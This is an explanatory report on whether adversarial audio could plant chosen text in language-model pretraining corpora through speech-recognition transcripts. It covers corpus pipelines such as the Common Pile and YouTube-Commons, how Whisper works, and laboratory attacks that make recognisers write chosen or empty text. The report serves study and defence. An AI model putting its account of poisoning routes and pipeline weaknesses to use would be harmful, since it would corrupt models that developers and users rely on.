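# Poisoning Language Model Pretraining Through Adversarial Audio in Transcribed Media

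## How recorded speech becomes training text, and what an attack would need

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from web pages, books, papers and code, but some is transcribed speech. Corpus builders run public videos or podcasts through a speech recogniser, a model that turns recorded speech into text, and add the transcripts to the corpus.

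A faint disturbance added to a recording can make a speech recogniser transcribe different words while people still hear the original ones. A recording altered in this way is called adversarial audio. This raises the questions of whether someone could use such audio to insert chosen text into a pretraining corpus, and whether that text would change a model trained on it. Planting material in training data to change a model's behaviour is called data poisoning.

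As of December 2026, there is no known public demonstration of the whole attack. Researchers have tested its steps separately, some many times and others barely, with different recognisers and usually for other purposes. The idea is several years old. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI had recently released with public weights, and listed some misuses that their results might allow. One was "data poisoning if Whisper is used to generate new text corpus from audio". They gave it half a sentence and ran no experiment on it. Using Whisper to generate text corpora was still hypothetical in 2022, but it no longer is.

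### One video's path into a corpus

The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text for pretraining, and it is unusually well documented. A 25-minute lecture would be about average in length among the videos transcribed for it.

The first step is collecting the recordings. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original speech under an open licence, and collected over 1.1 million videos from them, totalling more than 470,000 hours. This manual selection was a check on who owned the recordings, because many uploaders put open licences on other people's work. A lecture enters this dataset only if its channel was selected.

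Software then cuts the recording into pieces short enough for the recogniser. Whisper, which Kandpal and colleagues used, works on 30 seconds at a time, so the lecture becomes about fifty pieces. Many pipelines also run voice activity detection, software that marks which parts contain speech, and discard the rest. This step can greatly affect how often the recogniser fails. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, searched several speech collections for clips on which a recogniser had obviously failed, either by repeating itself or by writing words where nobody spoke. It had failed on 0.41% of clips in a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos whose makers had cut it to speech, and on 54.70% in a YouTube collection without such cutting. The second collection also has much more background noise, so segmentation cannot explain the whole difference, but a failure rate measured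 on one kind of pipeline is clearly a poor guide to the rate on another.

The recogniser's transcript of the lecture becomes a text document, which is then filtered. Kandpal and colleagues checked that each YouTube transcript was in English, dropped very short or toxic ones, and masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They did not apply their text-quality classifier, which they reserved for web pages, or their test for improbable word sequences, which they used mainly on scanned books. They then removed near-duplicates, defined as documents that share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. Of 1,129,692 transcripts, 998,104 (88%) remained. None of these steps compares the transcript with the audio, so they cannot detect a fluent English sentence that nobody spoke.

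Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma v0.1-1T, a seven-billion-parameter model, on about a trillion tokens, of which 4.7 billion, or 0.47%, came from the transcripts. Training used each transcript once and the Wikimedia text six times. The team excluded the transcripts from the final phase of training, for which it kept only sources it considered high in quality. Our lecture is in the corpus, but an average transcript has only about 4,700 tokens, or about one part in 200 million of the mix.

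The Common Pile is not a lone case: *Common Corpus* (2025), another open collection, includes the audio transcripts of 2,063,066 YouTube videos.

### How Whisper turns sound into words

Whisper is widely used. Zolkepli counts roughly 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, large-v3, compared with 568,000 for its nearest open competitor. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the original models on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022).

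The software first converts the recording to 16,000 samples per second. It then measures the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands, using 25-millisecond slices that start 10 milliseconds apart. Half a minute of speech becomes an 80-by-3,000 grid of numbers. A neural network called the encoder turns the grid into an internal representation, and a second network, the decoder, uses that to write the transcript one token at a time. The decoder's first tokens indicate the language, whether anyone is speaking, and whether to transcribe or translate, and the words follow.

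Each token depends both on the sound and on the tokens before it. If x is the audio and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens, the probability of a whole transcript is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Without x, this is the formula for an ordinary language model, which is why Radford and colleagues describe the decoder as an "audio-conditional language model". When the speech is clear, the audio mostly determines the next word. When the audio is weak or missing, Zolkepli explains, the decoder falls back on what text usually looks like and still writes something fluent. Early versions of Whisper, for example, inserted plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many training transcripts named the speaker. Radford and colleagues trained this behavior away, but still reported cases of "complete hallucination", where the transcript has nothing to do with the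 recording.

Whisper's mistakes can read like normal prose, so a filter that looks for garbled text may well let them through. But an attacker who wants Whisper to produce a specific, unusual sentence has to overcome the decoder's tendency to choose likelier ones.

Whisper's transcription of one 30-second window can also affect the next. The model predicts timestamps along with the words, and the usual procedure uses them to decide where the next window starts. The procedure can also give the decoder the text of one window as context for the next. Radford and colleagues warn that a bad transcription in one window may therefore damage the following ones. They added several safeguards, such as retrying when the output is too repetitive or too improbable, but not everyone uses them. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for serving models in production, lacks both the thresholds behind these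 safeguards and the option of carrying text forward. Two corpus builders who both use Whisper can therefore get different text from the same file.

### What counts as an attack, and how researchers measure one

An attacker adds a disturbance δ to a recording x to change what the recogniser writes. Any error counts as success in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack must make the recogniser write a particular text. Olivier and Raj call untargeted attacks much easier, since even gibberish counts. Gibberish is a nuisance in a corpus, but it doesn't insert a claim the attacker chose, so the poisoning risk comes almost entirely from targeted attacks.

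An attack also depends on whether the attacker has the target model's weights (white-box access) or not (black-box access). Anyone can download Whisper's weights, and Olivier and Raj used them to make Whisper transcribe most of a small set of recordings as a fixed sentence. But a corpus builder may use a different size of Whisper, a fine-tuned copy or a private recogniser. The attacker then has to rely on transfer, meaning that audio crafted against one model also works on another. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) caution in *Hearing the Unspoken* that weaknesses found in one generation of recognisers do not necessarily carry over to the next.

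Researchers usually state the size of the disturbance as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a quieter change. At 20 decibels the recording has a hundred times the energy of the disturbance, and at 40 decibels it has ten thousand times. Xie and colleagues prefer this ratio to a cap on the size of the change at each sample, which tracks human hearing poorly. But the ratio still measures energy, and a hiss that loud music would cover can be easy to hear in a pause between sentences, so only listening tests can show whether people notice.

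The standard measure of damage is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the recogniser replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. For example, if a speaker says the ten words "The town council votes on the new budget on Tuesday" and the recogniser writes "The town council notes the new budget on Tuesday night", it has replaced one word, dropped one and added one, so the WER is 3/10, or 30%. The WER can exceed 100%. If someone says only "thank you" and the recogniser transcribes both words correctly but adds five more, the WER is 250%.

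WER is a poor guide to poisoning. If the recogniser had made only one error, writing "Thursday" for "Tuesday", the WER would be just 10%, but the transcript would send people to the meeting on the wrong day. WER also counts harmless differences of format as errors. Radford and colleagues saw it fall by up to half on some datasets after they standardised details such as contractions. Nor does it measure which wrong words appeared. When Xie and colleagues raised a recogniser's WER from about 2% to 35.6% at 20 decibels, they showed that they could corrupt a transcript, but not that they could choose its words. Targeted attacks need a stricter test, such as Olivier and Raj's, which counted a success only if Whisper wrote the target sentence exactly.

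### The conditions that must all hold

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a four-stage path for planted web text: someone injects the text into web pages, a crawler collects it, it survives the processing that turns a crawl into training data, and it resurfaces when a user talks to the trained model. The path for audio is longer because the text does not exist until a speech recogniser produces it.

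1. The corpus builder collects the recording. The evidence here is documentary: what builders have published about their sources and how they chose them. For the Common Pile, an uploader outside the listed channels had no way in.

2. The alteration survives processing. Between the attacker's file and the recogniser there may be a video platform's compression, a second compression on download, resampling and cutting. Olivier and Raj fed their altered files straight to Whisper, so their results do not bear on this. Tests with real codecs and real uploads do.

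3. The recogniser writes the intended text. Laboratory attacks are the main evidence. Measurements of what recognisers invent with no attacker present belong beside them, as a baseline: an odd sentence in a transcript is no proof that anyone put it there.

4. The text passes curation, which covers all the filtering, deduplication and rewriting that decide what enters a corpus. Builders' descriptions of their filters help, and experiments that send planted text through such filters help more.

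5. Enough of the text remains to change the model. Only training experiments can answer this, in which researchers plant a known amount of text and measure what the finished model does.

Success rates from the literature cannot simply be multiplied to estimate how often a recording would deliver its text. If the first four conditions each held half the time, one recording in sixteen would succeed, but the calculation needs rates for files that have been through a video platform. Laboratory tests on clean files fed directly to a recogniser do not measure those rates. The last condition also differs from the others because it depends on how much text arrives from all the recordings together. An attacker can make up for a low success rate with more uploads, but not for a rate of zero at any step.

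### Three things that are easy to confuse with it

Most of the publicity about hidden sounds in 2026 has concerned assistants that are listening live. The OECD incident monitor entry *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026) describes signals in podcasts, videos or music that make smart speakers and phones take unrequested actions. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) also concerns models that take in sound directly. These attacks must work immediately, on a model that is already trained, and don't depend on audio passing through a corpus. Live speech is harder to alter than a file for upload, however, because the attacker doesn't have the full recording in advance. Xie and colleagues had to disturb speech that the speaker had not yet uttered, so they used a language model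 to predict it. Someone preparing a file for upload has the whole recording and as much time as they like.

An attacker can also poison the recogniser. The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) adds a trigger sound to recordings used to fine-tune Whisper, and a chosen phrase to the matching transcripts, so that the model learns to output the phrase when the sound is present. This requires access to the recogniser's training data. Olivier and Raj's attacks change only the recording and leave the recogniser as it is.

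The strongest argument against adversarial audio is that plain lying is easier. A person who wants a false claim in a corpus can say it clearly into a microphone. The recogniser will transcribe it correctly, no compression will remove it, and three of the five conditions reduce to one, getting past curation. Lying in text is even simpler. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that declared him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and found leading chatbots repeating the claim within a day. The example shows that planting a falsehood can take little skill, although a day is too short for pretraining and the chatbots had probably found the page by web search.

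The advantage of adversarial audio over ordinary speech is concealment. Viewers, moderators and the channel's owner would hear an innocent lecture while the corpus received different text, possibly a string of words that would sound absurd if spoken. This helps an attacker only where a person listens and would object. Playing all the recordings behind the Common Pile's transcripts would take more than 53 years, so a lie spoken aloud in one of them would also have had a good chance of going unheard.

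## Documents: which training corpora contain machine transcripts

Adversarial audio can put text into a corpus only if speech recognition software transcribes the audio. Public video also supplies text that wasn't produced by speech recognition, so "YouTube transcripts" in a list of training data may or may not be vulnerable to this attack.

Some YouTube uploaders supply their own caption files, and YouTube's speech recogniser captions many other videos automatically. A corpus builder can also ignore existing captions, download the audio and transcribe it with a recogniser such as Whisper. An altered recording can change automatic captions and new transcripts, but not captions that a person typed. YouTube's automatic captions are harder to target than Whisper's output because Google keeps its recogniser private.

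*YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) is a speech dataset of more than 500,000 hours of Creative Commons video from YouTube, sorted by type of caption. Users uploaded the captions for 86,400 hours, and YouTube's recogniser wrote them for 335,845 hours, or about four-fifths of the captioned total. Another 144,174 hours are unlabelled, mainly because Li and colleagues could not tell which language the video was in. The share of machine-written captions may be higher still, because uploaders can run a recogniser themselves and attach the result, and Li and colleagues describe the uploaded captions only as "(possibly) manually generated".

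The automatic captions were much worse as training material. Li and colleagues trained one English recogniser on 100,000 utterances with uploaded captions and another on 100,000 with automatic captions. The first got 14.9% of characters wrong and the second 32.3%, and the difference came from text that the second recogniser left out. Training a recogniser requires sound and text that match, so the team had first used a separate acoustic model to score how well each caption fitted the sound and discarded the poor matches. The Common Pile's filters include no such check, and someone who only wants text has little reason to go back to the audio after transcribing it.

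YODAS is training material for speech recognisers, so its hour count measures the supply of machine captions on YouTube, not how much of that text has gone into language models.

### The Common Pile's share

Every step from video to language model is public for the Common Pile. Its public download page for the transcripts, *Creative Commons YouTube* (2025), lists just under a million documents and 18.6 gigabytes of text after filtering. The source videos include lectures, tutorials, reviews, speeches and vlogs.

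The filtered Common Pile has 233.8 million documents and 1,838.3 gigabytes of text. The transcripts are 0.43% of the documents but 1.0% of the text, because they are longer than the average document. Their share of training, which is the figure that matters for poisoning, was lower, at 0.47%, because Kandpal and colleagues repeated many of the other sources.

Kandpal and colleagues trained two language models of the same size on this mixture. Comma v0.1-1T, the model in the lecture example, was trained on one pass through it. Comma v0.1-2T was trained on two, which together included about 9.4 billion tokens of transcripts. On a set of standard tests, Comma v0.1-1T averaged 54.7%, slightly higher than older models of its size with similar training budgets, such as Meta's first LLaMA (53.4%). Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model with 36 times as much training data, averaged 71.3%.

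The Common Pile also contains a large amount of speech transcribed by people, so a corpus can be rich in spoken language without depending much on speech recognition. Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament, takes up only half as much space as the YouTube transcripts, but Kandpal and colleagues used it six times when training the first Comma model. It therefore supplied 14.4 billion tokens, about three times as many as YouTube did.

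### YouTube-Commons and Common Corpus

Kandpal and colleagues could have used far more video, but they left out YouTube-Commons, a collection by the French company Pleias, because they could not trust its licence information. Pleias has used YouTube-Commons in its own corpus and offers the collection to others.

The size of YouTube-Commons depends on the version and on what one counts. Makaryan's *Transcribing YouTube Videos for LLM Training* describes over two million transcripts with nearly 30 billion words. Oumi, which makes software for training models, reports nearly 45 billion words in 22.7 million transcripts of 3.2 million videos. That is about seven transcripts per video, because the count includes automatic translations. A mistake in an original transcript would probably carry over into its translations. Oumi lists the collection as a pretraining dataset in its software.

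How much of this text is in *Common Corpus*, Pleias's own pretraining collection of about two trillion tokens, is less clear. The transcripts are in a part called Open Web, together with Wikipedia, Wikisource and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Open Web has 73.2 billion tokens, or 3.7% of the corpus, so the transcripts must make up less than that. It has only 33.2 billion words, so it cannot contain the full 45-billion-word version. Pleias trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on Common Corpus, plus three passes over a filtered subset, and a 350-million-parameter model on the filtered subset alone.

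It is also uncertain who or what wrote those transcripts. On a newer dataset page, *YouTube Commons and EUVoxCommons*, Pleias says it made new transcripts with a "state of the art" recogniser because YouTube's are "frequently faulty". This and the automatic translations suggest that the earlier releases used YouTube's captions. If so, the text in Common Corpus is probably a mixture of uploaded and automatic captions, and adversarial audio could have affected only the automatic ones. Replacing faulty captions is a sensible improvement for most users of the data, but in the new version the recogniser transcribes every video from its audio, including those whose uploaders had typed accurate captions.

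Pleias says the new version will total 4.4 million videos and 1,094,136 hours, more than twice the Common Pile's. Only 287,273 of those hours are ready for use. Pleias is still processing another 159,384, and the remaining 647,479 are an estimate for a part it is still collecting.

Pleias also puts the audio in the same files as the transcripts, which it describes as a common expectation for training multimodal models (models that handle sound or images as well as text). An altered recording could affect such a model through its false transcript, as it could any language model. The model could also learn to associate the altered sound with the wrong words, which is closer to the poisoning of a recogniser in *Hidden in Plain Sound*. Developers who train on such pairs have a stronger reason to check them. Some pipelines that produce pseudo-labels (machine transcripts used as correct answers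 in training), such as Granary's, filter out suspected hallucinations.

### Reports about OpenAI and Google

The largest reported use of machine transcripts is OpenAI's. *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI* (Metz et al., 2024), published in The New York Times, reported that OpenAI had run short of good English text by late 2021. According to six of its sources, the company built Whisper to transcribe YouTube videos and podcasts. A team then transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos, and OpenAI included the text in the training data for GPT-4, released in 2023.

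Based on accounts from five people with knowledge of Google's practices, the same investigation found that the company had transcribed YouTube videos for its own models.

The article names none of these people and cites no internal document about the transcription. Still, several people supported each main claim, and neither company's reply contradicted them. OpenAI said it uses "numerous sources" of data. Google confirmed that its models "are trained on some YouTube content" under agreements with creators, which leaves open whether it used transcripts, sound or pictures. Google also said it had no knowledge of what OpenAI had done. OpenAI therefore probably trained GPT-4 on machine transcripts, but the figure of a million hours is less certain than that. Many outlets repeated the figure, including Fortune (2024) and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos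 to Train GPT-4*, but they were relaying the Times and did not confirm it independently.

At the Common Pile's rate of about 10,000 tokens per hour, OpenAI's million hours of video would have yielded some ten billion tokens. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4's training corpus, but Metz gives 3.6 trillion tokens for PaLM 2, a Google model of the same year. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.3% of that. This comparison is rough, but it puts the transcripts' share in the same range as in the Comma models.

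According to Heise's *AI companies used subtitles from thousands of YouTube videos for model training*, Apple, Anthropic, Nvidia and Salesforce used a dataset of existing YouTube subtitles, including those of educational channels from MIT and Harvard, so they didn't have to transcribe the audio themselves. Adversarial audio could have reached their models only through automatically generated subtitles, and the exposure depends on how many of those the dataset contained. General accounts of "training on YouTube" tend to count this dataset together with OpenAI's million hours, which overstates the evidence for poisoning through audio.

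### What the companies disclose

Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of generative AI to publicly describe their training data. The law requires little detail; its text in the legal database AGORA calls for documentation that includes "a high-level summary". The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that neither company identifies specific datasets. The firm expects many other developers to model their disclosures on these two.

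OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* confirms that the company trains on audio. It mentions "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content" from public sources, partners, users, and OpenAI's staff and contractors, along with synthetic data. But a developer can train a model on audio directly, without transcribing it. The summary does not indicate whether OpenAI still transcribes videos for its text corpus, which recogniser it would use, or how it would filter the output. It describes the processing only as "a variety of techniques".

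Companies also have a legal reason to be vague about their pipelines. YouTube's rules forbid automated downloading. Shortly before the Times article appeared, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said that transcribing its videos for AI training would be a "clear violation" of its policies, as Gizmodo reported. The documentary evidence is therefore strongest for small open models and weakest for the models most people use.

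Finding out whether anyone tampered with a recording requires comparing its transcript with the audio, because even complete documentation would not reveal it. Open collections at least make this possible. Each transcript in YouTube-Commons, for example, comes with the video's YouTube ID, title, channel and date, according to Princeton University's data catalogue. An outsider who finds a strange sentence can look up the video and listen, as long as it is still online.

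### Channel selection as a gate

The number of hours in a corpus matters less to an attacker than who can add to them. The Common Pile's transcripts come from about 2,000 channels, which supplied more than 500 videos each on average. By Princeton's count, the two million videos in YouTube-Commons come from more than 400,000 channels, or about five per channel. Oumi's larger count puts the number of channels at 721,136.

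Li and colleagues went further and deliberately searched for obscure videos. They took search terms from Wikipedia in many languages, giving priority to the less common ones, and queried YouTube for openly licensed videos. The search kept returning the same popular results, so they also collected the other videos on every channel they found. This is a good way to diversify a speech dataset, but it also means that a video doesn't need an audience or a reputation to be included.

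Kandpal and colleagues' list of channels offers some protection against adversarial audio, although they did not choose the channels for that purpose. It excludes uploads from strangers and copies of other people's videos, which could differ from the originals in ways that nobody would notice. It does not protect against altered audio from a channel already on the list. The channel's owner could alter a recording, as could anyone who took over the account or supplied the channel with a finished file. A reviewer who approves a channel because its lectures are original and clearly spoken has not checked the audio of each one, and could hardly do so with hundreds of videos per channel.

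Collection dates further limit the opportunity for attack. Kandpal and colleagues assembled the collection in late 2024, so nothing uploaded since then can affect version 0.1. Pleias is still collecting, and its published sample includes videos from 2026. By contrast, members of the public cannot upload to the same company's European Parliament collection, which contains 387,082 hours of recordings from the parliament's own events.

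Nothing comparable is known about the largest case, OpenAI's. Metz's sources described how much video OpenAI transcribed and who helped gather it, but not how the team chose the channels. A stranger would have had almost no way to get audio into a million hours of video from established broadcasters and universities, but nearly anyone could have done so if the video came from an open crawl.

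## Laboratory tests: making a speech recogniser write chosen text

After a corpus builder collects an altered recording, the attack still depends on the speech recogniser writing the attacker's words. Researchers have made recognisers write chosen sentences in many tests, often by adding disturbances that are hard to hear. But in nearly all of these tests, the sentence was short, the recording was a brief clip, and the researchers had the model's weights.

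### Why a small change can be enough

A speech recogniser can assign a probability to every possible transcript of a recording, and it outputs one of the most likely. The correct transcript is normally much more probable than the others, but how much more depends on the value of every audio sample, and half a minute of audio at Whisper's sampling rate contains 480,000 samples. Changing one sample slightly makes almost no difference, but slight changes to all of them can make a large difference if each one favours the same wrong transcript.

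Anyone with the model's weights can calculate those directions. In random noise, some changes make the wrong transcript more likely and others make it less likely, so they mostly cancel out. A recogniser can therefore work well in a noisy room and still fail on a much quieter disturbance designed to fool it.

### DeepSpeech in 2018

Before 2018, researchers could synthesise strange sounds that recognisers would transcribe as a chosen command, but the best method for altering an existing recording could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that the chosen phrase didn't have to sound like the original. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, then a leading recogniser, with full access to its weights. For each of 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, they picked ten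 wrong phrases at random. DeepSpeech transcribed all 1,000 altered clips exactly as the chosen phrases.

The disturbances' peaks were on average 31 decibels quieter than the recordings' peaks. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Because their measure compares peaks, it is not interchangeable with the SNR. The 95% interval ran from 15 to 45 decibels below the recording, and listeners would probably notice a disturbance at the loud end of that range.

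Longer phrases needed louder disturbances, by about 0.1 decibels per extra character. Another 100 characters, roughly one long sentence, would therefore add ten decibels, multiplying the energy by ten. Longer recordings seemed to make the task easier, but Carlini and Wagner could not establish this with statistical confidence. DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second, about three times as fast as people speak. Carlini and Wagner reached that limit, though with louder disturbances, and also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music with no speech as chosen phrases.

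One of their refinements shows that such results can be fragile. It made the disturbances quieter, at 38 decibels below the recording, but it worked reliably only with the simplest way of turning DeepSpeech's probabilities into text. When the software searched more thoroughly for the best transcript, the output often resembled the chosen phrase without matching it, even though neither the model nor the audio had changed. The same could happen with Whisper, whose output also depends on the software that runs it.

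### Whisper: 17 clips and one short sentence

DeepSpeech calculates a probability for each letter in each slice of sound. Whisper's decoder also uses the words it has already written, so an attack that works on DeepSpeech may not work on Whisper. Carlini and Wagner's method worked poorly on Whisper, and Olivier and Raj had to adapt it. They then used full access to the weights to attack nine Whisper models. The target text was always the same five-word command for Google's assistant to open a website. The recordings were 17 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

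| Whisper model | Parameters (millions) | Clips transcribed as the target, out of 17 | Average SNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, English-only | 39 | 16 (94.1%) | 41.3 |
| Base, English-only | 74 | 17 (100%) | 38.7 |
| Small, English-only | 244 | 14 (82.4%) | 40.0 |
| Medium, English-only | 769 | 13 (76.5%) | 40.5 |
| Tiny, multilingual | 39 | 14 (82.4%) | 36.6 |
| Base, multilingual | 74 | 13 (76.5%) | 35.1 |
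| Small, multilingual | 244 | 9 (52.9%) | 32.0 |
| Medium, multilingual | 769 | 11 (64.7%) | 29.5 |
| Large, multilingual | 1,550 | 14 (82.4%) | 26.6 |

These rates are rough because each is based on only 17 clips. Fourteen successes out of 17 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 60% to 95%, and many of the differences between individual models may be chance. The English-only models seem easier to attack than the multilingual ones of the same sizes, with 60 successes out of 68 compared with 47 out of 68. Olivier and Raj also attacked a SpeechBrain recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech, and it wrote the target for all 17 clips.

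Olivier and Raj say they counted an attack as successful only if the SNR was above 30 decibels. But the average SNR was 26.6 decibels for the large model and 29.5 for the multilingual medium one, so some of the attacks they counted must have fallen short. The published averages do not show how many of the large model's 14 successes met the threshold. At 26.6 decibels, the recording still has more than 450 times the energy of the disturbance, though relative to the recording, that disturbance has about 30 times as much energy as the one that worked on the smallest English-only model. The attack works on Whisper large, but the disturbance is louder than the SNR of 35 to 45 decibels in the paper's abstract implies. Olivier and Raj report no listening test, so it is unclear how many people would notice it.

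Ordinary noise affects Whisper much less than an attack does. When Olivier and Raj added white noise as strong as the speech, the large model's WER rose from 1.6% to only 32.6%. An untargeted attack at 35 decibels, with less than a three-thousandth of the white noise's energy, raised it to 45.3%. The SpeechBrain recogniser is about the size of Whisper's small multilingual model. In white noise, SpeechBrain's WER was 89.1% and the Whisper model's was only 52.0%, but under attack they were 75.9% and 75.4%. Whisper's huge and varied training set had made it better at handling noise but no better at resisting an attacker. A corpus builder therefore can't infer from Whisper's performance on bad recordings whether it would write an attacker's text.

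Computing power is a minor obstacle. Olivier and Raj had to compute a new disturbance for every recording, but for the medium model that took only about 25 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

### Sounds that silence Whisper or switch its task

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a single sound that affects Whisper whatever the speaker says. They found one for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium. When this 0.64-second sound comes just before a clip, Whisper outputs the marker that ends a transcript and writes nothing else. This worked on 97.8% to 99.7% of LibriSpeech clips, depending on the model, and on at least 92% of clips from other collections, including TED talks and BBC television. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The clips that Whisper still transcribed were mostly much longer than the rest, and in most cases their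 transcripts lost more than half their words.

This gives an attacker a lot of control over the recogniser, but an empty transcript adds nothing to a corpus. The Common Pile's builders would have discarded it as too short. Deleting a qualification or a correction could distort a text, but this sound blanked the transcripts of whole clips and could not target particular words. Raina and colleagues expect people to use such sounds to get past automatic moderation or to protect private conversations from transcription.

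Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, found that fainter and shorter sounds could still silence two of the smaller Whisper models. They also tried partial suppression, in which Whisper may write a few words before it stops. Their evidence for partial suppression is weak because two of their results tables contradict each other, they ran most of the experiments only once, and their search for a sound that would work on the larger model did not converge. Even if it worked perfectly, partial suppression would only shorten or damage the transcript of what the speaker said.

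Whisper's medium model can either transcribe foreign speech or translate it into English. *Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024) describes a universal sound that made the model translate when the user had asked for a transcript. The shortest and faintest version worked on about 43% of French clips, and a much louder five-second version worked on about 98%. The output was nearly always either fully English or the usual French transcript. The English text still follows what the speaker says, so someone who wanted a false claim in the corpus would have to say it aloud in French, and any French speaker could hear it.

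Olivier and Raj had earlier attacked the part of Whisper that detects a recording's language. This attack gives the attacker even less control over the transcript. For languages with little training data, such as Armenian and Lithuanian, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of two languages.

### Speech translation

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closer to what a poisoner would need in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked models that translate speech in one language into text in another, mainly the Seamless family but also Canary, again with access to the weights. They paired each of 12 recordings, in six languages, with each of five short insults and retorts, such as "Shame on you", for 60 cases. When translating into English, Seamless Large produced the intended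 meaning in 52 of the 60 cases with the disturbance at its default strength. A stronger disturbance raised this to 59, and a weaker one reduced it to 32.

These rates are not comparable with Olivier and Raj's, because Liu and colleagues scored meaning rather than exact words. They counted "Have you no shame?" as a success when the target was "Shame on you". This is arguably the better test of whether an attack could plant a false claim, since a paraphrase in a corpus would do much the same harm, but it would be too lenient for a backdoor that depends on an exact string of words.

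The attack could also work in output languages it was not designed for. Audio that Liu and colleagues designed only for English output gave the intended meaning in German in 27 of 60 cases. When they designed it for English, Mandarin, German and French together, it also succeeded in Italian in 53 cases and in Spanish in 55. They attribute this to such models representing meaning independently of language.

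At the default strength, Liu and colleagues' own measurements do not support their claim that the changes are imperceptible. The altered speech scored 1.4 on a standard automatic measure of speech quality, where the best possible score is about 4.5. They also asked 20 people to rate the audio, and concluded that most of the disturbances did not significantly affect how listeners perceived the content of the speech, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody would notice. With the weaker disturbance, the quality score rose to about 2.4, but the attack then worked only about half the time.

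The second method needs no speech. The researchers generated music that Seamless Large "translated" into a chosen English sentence in nine cases out of ten. When they played a more robust version through a loudspeaker and recorded it, about half of the attempts succeeded. Listeners rated the music highly, and unexplained music in a video is less suspicious than hiss.

The paper describes an attacker who replaces part of a YouTube video's soundtrack, or hides the music in a video or podcast, so that a platform's automatic translation displays the attacker's sentence. Liu and colleagues offer these scenarios as motivation but did not test them. Their experiments used models whose weights they had, but the weights of YouTube's models are private. A platform would also compress the audio before it reached a recogniser.

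### Recognisers whose weights the attacker lacks

White-box results apply when a corpus builder uses a public version of Whisper and the attacker knows which one. Otherwise, the attack has to transfer from another model.

The silencing sounds do not transfer between sizes of Whisper. A sound that Raina and colleagues made for the tiny model silenced no clips on the base, small or medium models, and one made for the medium model silenced none on the smaller models. Wong and Shen got the same result with their two models. When Raina and colleagues designed one sound against four models together, it worked on two of them. They suggest that the sounds fail to transfer because the marker that ends a transcript has no natural sound, so each model associates it with something different. This explanation applies only to silencing attacks. Ordinary words do have natural sounds, so chosen text might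 transfer better.

The largest test with chosen text found no transfer. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in their random starting values. They altered 98 clips to produce 11 target phrases, such as "open the door", which gave them 17,243 clips that worked on the copy they had attacked. None made any other copy write the target phrase, or even include it among its ten most likely transcripts. They then trained copies with identical starting values, and still nothing transferred, apparently because graphics processors introduce small random differences during training. A second attack method, chosen because it should transfer more easily, produced another 239,968 clips, none of which transferred.

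Some of their disturbances did carry over to another copy when the target was the recogniser's own second choice for the clip. In their example, a recogniser that hears "Mary had a little lamb" might rank "Mary belittled a lamb" second. For such targets, 6.5% of the quieter disturbances and 40% of the louder ones carried over. A similar-sounding substitution can matter, since changing "can" to "can't" reverses a sentence, but the attacker is limited to the recogniser's near-misses for that recording.

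DeepSpeech is now an old design, and later papers report more success. Wong and Shen cite two from 2023 that describe transferable attacks. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) write in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* that one of these, TransAudio, can insert, delete or replace individual words. The 2020 result is therefore good evidence that targeted transfer is difficult, but not that it is impossible.

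Fine-tuned models are a different case because they start from the public weights and remain similar to them. Many organisations adapt a public recogniser to their own language or subject and keep the result private. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, tested whether this secrecy protects them. They fine-tuned four public recognisers, two of them versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic speech. They then used only the original public models to design disturbances with an SNR of at least 27 decibels, and tested the altered clips on the fine-tuned models.

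The attack raised the average word error rate (WER) of the fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 92.6%. For the copy of Whisper large-v3-turbo fine-tuned in Polish, WER rose from 9.6% to 68.4%. The public versions did even worse on the same audio, so fine-tuning gave only a little protection. The attack still worked on models that Nafez and colleagues had fine-tuned on up to 1,000 hours of speech. The main purpose of their paper is to propose a defence.

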